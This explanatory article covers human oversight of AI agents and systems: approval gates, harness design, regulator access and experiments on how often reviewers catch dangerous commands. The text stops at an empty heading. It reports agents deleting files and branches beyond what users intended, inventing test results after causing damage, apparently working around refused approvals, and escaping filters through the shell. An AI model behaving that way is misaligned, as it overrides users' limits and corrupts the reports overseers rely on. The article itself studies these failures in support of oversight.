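# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI systems and regulators' access to AI operations

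## What human oversight and regulator access are

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and can correct, override or stop it. Regulator access is what a public authority can see, test and question inside the companies that build and use such systems. Lawmakers rely on both. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Outside the law, the usual advice for automating a task is to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person stays involved while the system runs.

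Researchers do not agree on what counts as oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines it as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary framework, defines it more strictly as a deliberate activity. Someone has to assign the job to a named person, train them for it and fit it into the organisation, and success is measured by how much the likelihood and severity of harm fall. A stop button that nobody has the job of pressing would arguably meet the first definition but would fail the second.

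### The people involved

The developer is the company that builds an AI model or system ("provider" in the AI Act). The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. If a bank buys credit-scoring software, the bank is the deployer and the software firm is the developer. A lender that builds and uses its own scoring model is both. The user is the person who works with the system and gives it tasks, and the overseer is the person whose job is to watch, approve, correct or stop it. The output also affects people who often never use the system, such as loan applicants.

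A regulator is a public authority with legal power over the developer or the deployer, such as a data protection authority or a US state attorney general. An independent evaluator is an outside organisation that tests AI systems. It usually has no such power, so it works with whatever access the developer agrees to give.

One person can hold several of these roles. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who is both user and overseer of a diagnostic tool. The radiologist overrides the tool when it misreads a scan, and reports the pattern of errors to colleagues who can have it retrained. Users of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by using tools such as commands or messages, are now normally overseers too, because developers design agents to ask the user for approval as they go. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden of oversight now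 falls almost entirely on users, although developers and deployers ought to share it. Users also have a conflict of interest, because they want the task finished but are supposed to hold it up when necessary.

### In, on and out of the loop

Suppose someone applies to a bank for $20,000 to refinance a student loan. The bank's AI system reads the application, fetches the credit record, computes a score and produces a refusal. What happens next depends on the oversight arrangement.

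With a human in the loop, an AI system that recommends refusing a loan must wait for a loan officer's decision. The officer reviews the score and the grounds for it, then confirms or rejects the refusal. Until then, the bank sends no letter and the applicant waits.

With a human on the loop, the system automatically sends refusal letters at the end of the day. Until then, the officer watches the queue on a screen and can stop any letter. The system sends every letter the officer hasn't stopped, even if the officer has gone home early.

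With a human out of the loop, the system refuses the loan and sends the letter within seconds. Nobody at the bank can step in, and a person looks at the case only if the applicant complains.

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight differ in what happens when the person does nothing. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare a person in the loop to a gate, because no decision can pass without a human act, and a person on the loop to a switch, which can redirect a process that runs unattended. They point out that a widely used scale of automation, published in 2000, treats the change from necessary to optional human action as just another small step. At its fifth level, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves. At its sixth, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer goes ahead.

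Engineers choose among these arrangements largely by how much time a decision allows. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), a human in the loop suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. A human on the loop suits cases where people may be too slow to decide or where not every action needs approval, and a human out of the loop suits craft that cannot communicate regularly with an operator. By that standard, a loan is an easy case for a human in the loop, since an applicant can wait a day. Banks that remove the loan officer do so for cost or convenience.

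Being "on" the loop also covers more than live monitoring. Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of oversight by timing. An officer who can stop a letter before it is sent oversees the system synchronously. A manager who reads last week's refusals oversees it asynchronously, too late for those applicants but in time to change the settings for later ones. A bank exercises control in anticipation when it decides beforehand that the system may grant loans by itself but may never refuse one, provided that the bank revises the rule in light of the results. The loan that looked out of the loop may therefore be part of a process that someone supervises. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports on a three-month study of periodic asynchronous review and predicts that this form will spread because it scales better as systems grow more autonomous.

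One system can also combine different oversight arrangements. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. A bank's system could likewise require human approval for large loans, issue small ones unless a person vetoes them, and block suspected fraud instantly. Saying that a product "has a human in the loop" therefore means little without specifying which of its actions the human oversees.

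Requiring a person's approval also doesn't guarantee that the person thinks about the decision. If an officer confirms every refusal without reading it, the officer's approval is required but adds no scrutiny, and Baum and Laux refuse to call such a person an overseer. They reserve "human oversight" for the on-the-loop role, arguing that someone whose approval the process needs has become part of it and is too close to judge it. This is a fair warning about rubber-stamping, but the definition seems too narrow. Approval requests are the main form of control that most users of AI agents have, and Baum and Laux themselves accept that one person may fill both roles. A similar problem has arisen in law. In the SCHUFA case, which Baum and Laux cite, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so a human signature later in the process may not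 make the outcome a human decision.

### Three traditions behind one phrase

Part of the confusion comes from the history of "human in the loop," which Mitchell and colleagues trace to three separate lines of work that put a person in the loop for different reasons.

In aviation, a human oversees the automation to prevent harm. The autopilot flies, and the pilot watches the instruments and takes over when something goes wrong. The best-known doubt about human oversight is what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As the machine does more, the operator gets less practice and is less ready to step in on the rare occasions when a human is needed.

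In the debate on autonomous weapons, the person is there to authorise force. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that select targets and fire only on a human command, those that do so under an operator who can override them, and those that do so with no human input. *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), matched these categories to a US directive that used different terms, calling the second a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". The 2012 report also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was formally on the loop but the supervision was too limited to matter. Much the same applies to the bank, where an officer cannot meaningfully exercise a veto over 600 refusals an hour.

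In machine learning, the human in the loop helps train the system. In active learning, the system selects the examples for which its predictions are least certain, and a human annotator labels them for use in training. The annotator has no role in protecting people or authorising the system's actions.

When a user clicks "approve" in an AI agent today, the click may serve all three purposes. It is supposed to catch a harmful step, it gives permission for the step, and the developer may later use it as a sign that the step was good. These purposes can conflict. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which people with approval fatigue (the habit of approving requests without reading them after many routine ones) approve plans unread, training treats the approvals as successes, and the system drifts towards plans that are easy to approve without scrutiny. They present this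 as a risk that follows from how developers train and evaluate such systems, and do not measure it in a deployed product. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because an approval is good training data only if the user considered the step before approving it.

### What "aligned with human values" can mean here

The purpose people often give for these checks, keeping AI systems aligned with human values, is too vague for an officer to apply when reviewing a case. It can mean at least three narrower things: that the action is what the user authorised, that it fits the deployer's policy, or that it respects the law and the rights of the people it affects. Writers on oversight expect overseers to check for even the third. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists outputs that put fundamental rights at risk, such as discriminatory ones, among the things overseers should recognise.

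In the earlier example of the refused loan, the officer told the system to work through the day's applications and refuse any that scored below 620. This applicant scored 604. The refusal is exactly what the officer authorised and complies fully with the bank's lending policy, and the officer approves it.

Suppose the score depends partly on how often former students of the applicant's college default on their loans, and the colleges with high default rates enrol mostly Black students. The bank may then be refusing Black applicants more often for a reason unrelated to how they handle money. US lawyers use the term disparate impact when a rule that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group more than others, and the lender may be breaking the law even if it never intended to discriminate. The officer's approval satisfies the first meaning of "aligned" but not the third, and nothing in the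 file would have shown the problem. Conversely, a system that ignored the cut-off to help an applicant in difficulty would breach the bank's policy but might violate nobody's rights.

In a similar real case, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M over AI* (2025), Earnest had used AI-based underwriting models since 2014, in a three-stage algorithmic process with "knockout rules", which reject an application on a single ground. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in *AG Campbell announces $2.5 million settlement with student loan lender*, alleged that the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court ruled on whether the models discriminated. The allegation concerns a test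 that the company should have run across its lending, and a person reviewing a single application could not have made up for its absence.

### Single decisions and whole operations

For example, suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two ethnic groups, and its system refuses 300 from one group and 450 from the other (the numbers are invented). An officer who reviews 20 files from each group will see about 6 refusals in one and 9 in the other. Even if the system treated both groups alike, chance would typically produce a gap of about three in a sample that small, so the officer has no grounds for suspicion. Across all 2,000 files the gap is 150, where chance would typically produce about 22. This is overwhelming evidence that the system treats the groups differently, but it is visible only in the totals. The officer also may not know which group an applicant belongs to.

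Gaube and colleagues build this into their framework by separating layers of oversight. Real-time overseers halt or change single outputs before they do harm. Systemic overseers review results over days or weeks and can see things that real-time overseers cannot, such as group fairness. A compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties. A deployer can staff all of these layers itself, so what a regulator adds is mostly independence. Unlike the bank's compliance officer, a public authority does not work for the managers who chose the cut-off. It can also compel a company to act, which an independent evaluator generally cannot.

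The overseer judges whether a particular action should go ahead, while the regulator judges whether the whole operation, including the overseer, is sound. The Massachusetts investigation of the student loan company Earnest covered manual as well as automated underwriting, according to National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG settles student loan lender AI-based fair lending violations*. The regulators alleged that both the company's models and its override processes lacked appropriate oversight. Override processes deserve scrutiny because officers who may overrule a model can approve some applicants and leave others in the same position refused, and Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can itself introduce errors and bias. Earnest had to set up a detailed governance structure, as DLA Piper noted in *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025), and must report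 regularly on its compliance, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025). The reporting duty lets the state keep monitoring the company after the investigation.

A regulator cannot stop a refusal letter from going out. Earnest's models had been in use for about eleven years by the time of the settlement, and a refused student needed the money at the start of term. Only someone inside the process can intervene that quickly. The regulator in turn depends on records of that person's decisions. If the bank doesn't record which refusals its officers overruled and why, an outsider cannot tell a careful officer from one who confirmed the refusals without reviewing them.

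## How human approval is built into deployed systems

Human approval of an AI agent's actions usually happens at an approval gate, where the software holds a proposed action until a person approves or refuses it. This works because the language model inside an agent cannot act by itself. It writes a request, such as to run a command or change a file, and an ordinary program around it, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) notes that this cycle can repeat hundreds of times in one session. The harness can pause at any point in the cycle for a person's approval.

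The AI company Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents did more than a user intended. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the log, in which a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a software project. Programmers keep some branches on their own machines (local branches) and others on a shared server (remote branches), where colleagues may be using them. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. An approval gate could have stopped the deletion only if every part of the gate worked.

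### Catching the action and rating its risk

A person can review an action only if the harness intercepts it first. Many harnesses apply their rules to built-in tools, such as a function for editing files, but agents can also use a shell, which runs any command typed into it. If the harness blocks a deletion through the built-in tool, the agent can often delete the same file with a shell command. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files and found this loophole in 77 of them. An agent would normally delete a remote branch through the shell too, so a rule about the file-editing tool would not have helped.

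Actions can also go unchecked when one agent hands work to another. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, an approval request from a nested agent appears on the outer run, where the application can handle it with the others, according to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*. But OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that automatic checks on incoming requests run only for the first agent in a chain, and advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the effect.

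The system must next decide whether the action needs human approval. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends fixed rules based on the type of action, its target, and signals such as the time of day and recent anomalies. A language model's assessment can be one input, but AWS advises against letting the model decide, because a malicious web page or file that the agent has read could cause it to rate a dangerous action as harmless. Under AWS's suggested baseline, the agent can read without approval, needs one reviewer for low-risk changes, and needs stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The agent could therefore list the branches freely but would need approval to delete them.

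According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted area that the operating system enforces. By default, Codex can edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, but it needs approval to edit files elsewhere or run a command that uses the network. Fetching an updated list of remote branches and deleting a remote branch both use the network, so the same rule could prompt the user to approve a harmless request and a destructive one in quick succession.

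Rules that match the wording of a command are easy to bypass. To prevent deletions, a filter would have to recognise several shell commands, a Python function and many alternatives. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports of filters that missed a command's real effect. Codex also requires approval whenever a connected app labels one of its tools as destructive, but this safeguard depends on the tool's developer having labelled it correctly.

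### The pause and the request for approval

When a rule requires a person's approval, the harness has to pause the run in a way that lets it resume later. In OpenAI's SDK, the run records an interruption instead of carrying out the action, then returns the pending request with a saved copy of its state. The application can store that copy for as long as the review takes and then resume the same run. In one of AWS's versions, the workflow issues a token and waits for an approval application to return it with the reviewer's decision. Long waits can cause failures. On one AWS service, an agent that is only waiting for a reviewer may stop answering the platform's health checks, and the platform ends the session after 15 minutes.

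Saving the agent's state doesn't prevent changes outside it. If the user approves the branch deletion after lunch, a colleague may have added work to one of those branches by then, and the approval would be based on an outdated list. A careful developer would have the harness check the list again before deleting anything.

Pausing for approval is only useful if the person can understand the request. AWS warns that showing the proposed action without the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences turns review into a formality. Many coding agents show little more than the command. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex prompt that followed a request to replace one word in a file. The user was asked to approve a script that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the replacement and searched the result, all run together as shell code. Short commands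 can be just as hard to judge, since a request to run a project's set-up script looks routine but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

For the branch deletion, a bare command might show only a name pattern, leaving the user to work out which branches it matched. A better request would list the branches and show that they are on the shared server and who last worked on each. It would also show whether anyone could restore them, which *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners.

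Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on managing the risks of AI agents, cite work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests or to show them harmless-looking summaries. The second kind exploits automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

### Approval, refusal and silence

LangChain, a framework for building agents, lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject each request. If the reviewer approves a command, the harness runs it and returns the result to the model. If the reviewer refuses, the agent normally looks for another way to finish the task, which is often what the user wants. But Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from Codex while debugging, after which it stopped asking and carried on working. The practitioner felt that Codex had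 found a way around the refusals, but couldn't tell whether it had done that or had continued in a way that respected them.

A user who refuses the branch deletion might mean "use a narrower pattern" or "leave the server alone", but a single "no" button gives them no way to say which. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let people either reject one action or rule out a whole approach.

If nobody answers an approval request, the gate holds the action, but without a time limit the agent may wait indefinitely. AWS lists this as a common mistake and advises developers to escalate unanswered requests to a second reviewer or a manager, or to fall back on a safe default, usually blocking the action. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI tells developers to block the action if the review times out. Reasonable time limits vary widely. Sample code from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company,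 waits up to seven days for someone to approve an expense claim.

Some runs have no human reviewer, such as an automated job that tests code overnight. OpenAI's documentation for Codex pairs a setting that never asks for approval with read-only access, which limits the harm the agent can do. When an automated reviewer stands in for the user, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ends such a run after repeated blocks. Blocking is the right default for work on old branches, which can wait until someone can review it.

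### Recording the decision

After the decision, the system should record who reviewed the action, when the request arrived, when the person answered and what they decided. AWS recommends logging all of this, along with any escalation. The two times are especially useful because they show how long the reviewer took. If someone approved forty branch deletions within two seconds, for example, it would be hard to argue that they had considered the decision carefully.

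Many users will have no such central record, because Codex does not export logs unless someone turns the feature on. The logs record each approval or refusal and whether it came from the user or a setting, which matters because both can otherwise look like consent. By default, they omit the text of the user's instructions for privacy. This is reasonable, but in the branch case it would remove the best evidence of what the user asked for.

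The log also needs to record what the action did, because the agent's own account is unreliable. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the damage, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and made false claims, such as invented test results, in 11%.

### What each arrangement lets a person judge

A user who approves each action can judge the exact command just before it runs. In the branch case, this is the best point to catch a bad pattern, provided the request lists the branches. Approving each action also takes the most attention. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

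Users can also approve a plan before the agent changes anything, and Codex has a read-only mode for working one out. A plan to "delete merged branches, local and remote" would have exposed the misunderstanding in plain English. But it might not have shown which branches would be deleted, and an agent can depart from a plan once it starts working. This suggests combining a plan with a few later checkpoints. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming once at the end, when a single early error may force a restart.

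Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building AI agents, has two tiers of human approval. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* explains them using an assistant that books time off. In the first tier, user confirmation, the employee sees the proposed booking and clicks "confirm" or "reject", and the agent carries out the booking if it is confirmed. In the second, return of control, the employee can also change the booking. The agent prepares it and hands it to the surrounding application, which gives the employee a form. In the example, the employee notices that the leave starts on a Sunday, corrects the date and submits the form, and the application makes the booking.

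Editing creates a new risk, because the agent checked only the original values. In AWS's example, an employee with five days of leave asks for three, which the agent accepts, and then changes the number to 100 in the form. Only the application's own validation can now stop the request. In the branches example, return of control could give the user a list of tick boxes, which seems ideal when most of the agent's choices are right and two are disastrous. Return of control takes more work to set up, because the developer has to build the form and the checks behind it.

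With a standing allow-rule, a person approves a whole class of future actions in advance. Such rules suit routine work, but the person decides before knowing the circumstances. A user who had told the agent to run every command beginning with "git", the program that manages branches, would never have been asked to approve the deletion. AWS therefore advises limiting each rule to a specific command, form of input or resource, making it revocable, and excluding high-risk actions or asking for fresh confirmation at intervals. OpenAI describes a narrower arrangement for its own use of Codex, in which the agent can reach expected internet addresses, cannot reach blocked ones and must ask about unfamiliar ones.

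In practice people often write broader rules. The Codex prompt for replacing one word also included an option to stop asking about that type of editing command. In another report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user of the coding agent Cursor switched off its delete protection so that it could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Writing rules carefully in advance may not solve the problem either. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that the participants wrote blocked less overreach than approving each action did. When participants could set a standing rule, they mostly chose "ask", which meant they still had to decide case by case.

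A person who watches an agent as it works can judge the direction of the work and interrupt it. OpenAI's browsing agent Operator required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, which the company called "watch mode". Operator also asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and declined some high-risk tasks, as Bengio and colleagues describe. An interrupt button works well when an agent is slowly rewriting the wrong file, but a branch deletion can finish in about a second, so the user would probably see it only afterwards. Watching is harder when several agents work at once, and one interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that it was impossible to see what the subordinate agents were doing.

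Reviewing an AI system's actions afterward gives the person the most information, because the results are known. The value of the review depends on whether those results can be undone. OpenAI advises Codex users to commit their work often, saving versions they can return to, and to review the agent's changes as they would a colleague's. It recommends read-only access for folders without version control. Zhong and colleagues found that the damage was permanent in 40% of the reports where they could determine whether it was, and some harm, such as leaking a password, can never be undone.

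Zhong and colleagues propose a file system called YoloFS, which makes later review safer by holding the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and the agent cannot accept its own changes. If the agent tries to read something sensitive, the system prompts the user first, because reading cannot be reversed. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents detected and undid the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the changes were still held for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS, with fewer interruptions for the user.

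This design is promising because people review effects rather than commands. But it covers only files that the agent reaches through the user's own machine. The remote branches are on a server, so YoloFS can't hold back the deletion once the agent has sent it. Any action that reaches another system, including an email or a payment, still needs approval beforehand.

### Remote help for driverless cars

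Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, described how its cars get help from remote workers in a 2024 post called *Fleet response*. When a car meets a situation that is ambiguous to its software, such as traffic cones that leave it unclear which lane is closed, it sends a question to a remote worker. The worker looks at the scene through the car's cameras and can answer the question, mark a lane as closed or propose a path. The software treats the answer as one input among several and remains in control of the driving.

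The remote worker therefore gives the car information, whereas the programmer at an approval gate gives a coding agent permission. The worker also has less power than the programmer, since the car may reject the worker's suggestion. This is reasonable because the software has a continuous view of the road, while the worker joins partway through, over a connection that may lag. But the worker is a weak check on the software, because the software determines when to request help and won't request it if it confidently misreads the cones.

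An unanswered request is also a bigger problem for a car than for software on a computer, where blocking an action is usually safe. A car that stops to wait may be standing in traffic. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent a surge of requests for confirmation at traffic lights that had gone dark. Waymo said the surge created a backlog and that the delayed answers added to congestion. Any deployer that relies on people to answer requests needs enough staff to handle them from all its machines at once.

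### What users see and misread

The 290 reports Zhong and colleagues collected date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agent products. They include 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, automatic approval let the action through, often because the user had turned off approval prompts, a setting programmers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt lacked the information the user needed to make an informed choice. Some reports fall into both groups.

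These figures show how approval fails but not how often, because a user who reads a prompt and stops a bad command has little reason to report it. The auto-approval cases are better evidence of the burden of prompts than of how well people read them, since a user who has turned prompts off has nothing to read. Flaws in the harness contributed to 218 reports and model errors to 168, so the user was not the most common weak point.

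Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Only 47.7% of the 107 said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. About a third had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked harder when the stakes were higher, as with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The branch deletion would fall into this category if the user recognised it as a deletion.

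The sample came largely from professional contacts and online communities, and people tend to overstate their diligence, so the true share of careful readers may be lower. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of its prompts, but careless approvals can't be distinguished from correct ones using that figure alone. Users' confidence is also a poor guide to how well they understand their agents. In the survey, 73% believed they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described their understanding as partial or absent.

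Some users also treat a permission as if it described the task. One interviewee gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. The agent stayed within its permissions, so no rule about file access would have flagged the extra changes. Developers can make a similar mistake by treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. Salerno and colleagues warn against this because a person may click "allow" out of fatigue or to meet a deadline.

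## How often human reviewers catch errors

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of harmful actions or errors that the reviewer stops. Everyday records are rarely enough to calculate it, because nobody knows how many the reviewer missed. To measure it, an experimenter has to plant errors and count how many the reviewer stops.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

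143 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a separate AI model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its catch rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other numbers in this table can be calculated from these.

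| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either reviewer could have stopped a command alone, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The automated reviewer alone stopped 89.0%, so the person added about half a percentage point. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only about 5% of those it missed, where a second opinion would have been most useful. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. The commands the software missed were presumably hard for people to recognise too.

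The 13.6% catch rate may not hold for programmers in general. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have read less carefully than someone whose files were at risk. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which often makes people more careful. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default. It does not report how many harmless commands the automated reviewer blocked in the experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. Still, only a very large distortion could explain the whole gap between 14% and 89%.

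### What approval rates show

Anthropic reports that in real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. They may well, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish this, because it also depends on how often the agent proposes something bad.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are harmful. A user who reads every request and refuses exactly those 30 approves 97%. A user who refuses 30 at random without reading any has the same approval rate, but would stop only about one of the harmful requests. We can only tell these users apart if we know which requests were harmful, which is why the experiment is better evidence than the production figure.

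Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but they approve nearly all permission prompts. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, and the user knows better than anyone whether it is the work they wanted. A permission prompt is more technical and often appears while the user is in the middle of something else. The difference suggests that people engage most with decisions that they can understand easily and that concern their own goals.

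But users may reject a plan without having found an error in it. Rejecting a plan takes little effort and may only mean "try again", and plans may be wrong more often than individual commands. Someone could send back three plans over style and then approve a fourth that deletes a colleague's branches. The 39% is evidence that users pay attention to plans, but it is weak evidence of how accurately they judge them.

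The 97% also excludes every request that users have chosen not to be shown. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written at least one standing rule that lets shell commands run without a permission prompt.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for whether the user had asked for the action. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This result is consistent with the experiment and comes from people doing their own work. However, it is weaker evidence that the type of review caused the difference, because users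 who leave manual approval on may do different work from those who switch to the automated reviewer.

### Where people catch more

People did much better in the experiment on standing rules mentioned earlier, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required, so they were not simply refusing everything.

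Several differences could explain why the participants outperformed Anthropic's testers. Each request described the action in plain words, with the data, recipient or amount involved. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so it was common, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. Overreach is also a looser standard than danger. For example, 30 of the 34 participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68% of the overreach. Participants were strictest about a public post announcing that the user was travelling, which 27 of them refused. But about a third let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and about a third let it read private messages.

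Errors in finished work are harder to spot than an unwanted action. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each to do with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the rest, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke a written requirement. The programmers knew the checks covered only basic functions.

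The programmers readily found the faults that the checks exposed, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). This average depends heavily on which tasks the experimenters chose, since the rate ranged from 8% on one to 75% on another. The programmers' confidence was almost useless as a warning of missed defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

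Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the figures don't prove that slower reading would have caught more defects. They do give an idea of how much time review takes. An agent that finishes a job in seconds saves much less time if a person then needs ten minutes to check it.

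### Fatigue, automation bias and lost awareness

The fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment looks like approval fatigue, although part of it could have another cause unless the vendor randomized when the dangerous command appeared. But fatigue accounts for a small part of the missed commands. If every tester had kept up the early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed about 874.

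Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts, and rotating people between overseeing agents and other work. These measures are sensible for anyone who reviews all day, but if a rested reviewer performs like a tester at the start of a session, they would still miss more than four in five dangerous commands.

Another obvious response to fatigue is to reduce the number of prompts, which Yan's experiment tested in a limited way. For one group of 44 people, a model automatically allowed 8 of the 18 actions and passed the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, to the participant. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the group that saw every action. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so reducing them may help more over a full working day.

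Automation bias can be present from the first prompt, and a good track record strengthens it. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This is partly reasonable, since checking everything a reliable assistant does would mostly be wasted effort. It becomes a problem when the reviewer cannot tell which action is the rare mistake.

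A visible failure can interrupt the habit, but apparently not for long. The programmers caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one where the checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference is statistically significant, but the second figure comes from only six people, so the experiment needs repeating.

Designers can also interrupt the habit. Mitchell and colleagues call this strategic friction and suggest, for instance, that the system prompt users at a high-stakes moment to state what assumption an approval rests on. They acknowledge early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce overreliance. If the effect of friction fades as quickly as the effect of a failed check seems to, a warning at the start of the day would achieve little, and the interruption would have to come at the moment of the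 dangerous action. The system would then have to identify dangerous actions, and if it could do that, it could block them.

Another remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. This addresses anchoring, the tendency to agree with an answer seen before forming one's own. In the earlier branch-deletion example, the user could write down which branches they expected to lose before the agent produced its list. A remote branch on the list would then stand out. Nobody could do this for hundreds of commands a day, so it suits a few serious decisions.

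Setting general rules beforehand does not seem to have the same benefit. In Yan's third group, the 35 people who set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data mostly chose to be asked each time. When asked, they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that set no rules and decided on every action. The comparison is imperfect because people who chose "never" for a category received no prompts about it, and some participants joined after random assignment had ended.

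Reviewers also need situation awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing and what state it has left things in. An agent can produce plans, commands and results faster than anyone can follow. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked. Someone who returns to a permission prompt after looking away has to work out what the agent has done before they can judge the action it proposes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes together, so that the reviewer can judge them as a whole. As with YoloFS, this is safe only if the changes can be delayed or undone.

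### Why practice can make overseers worse

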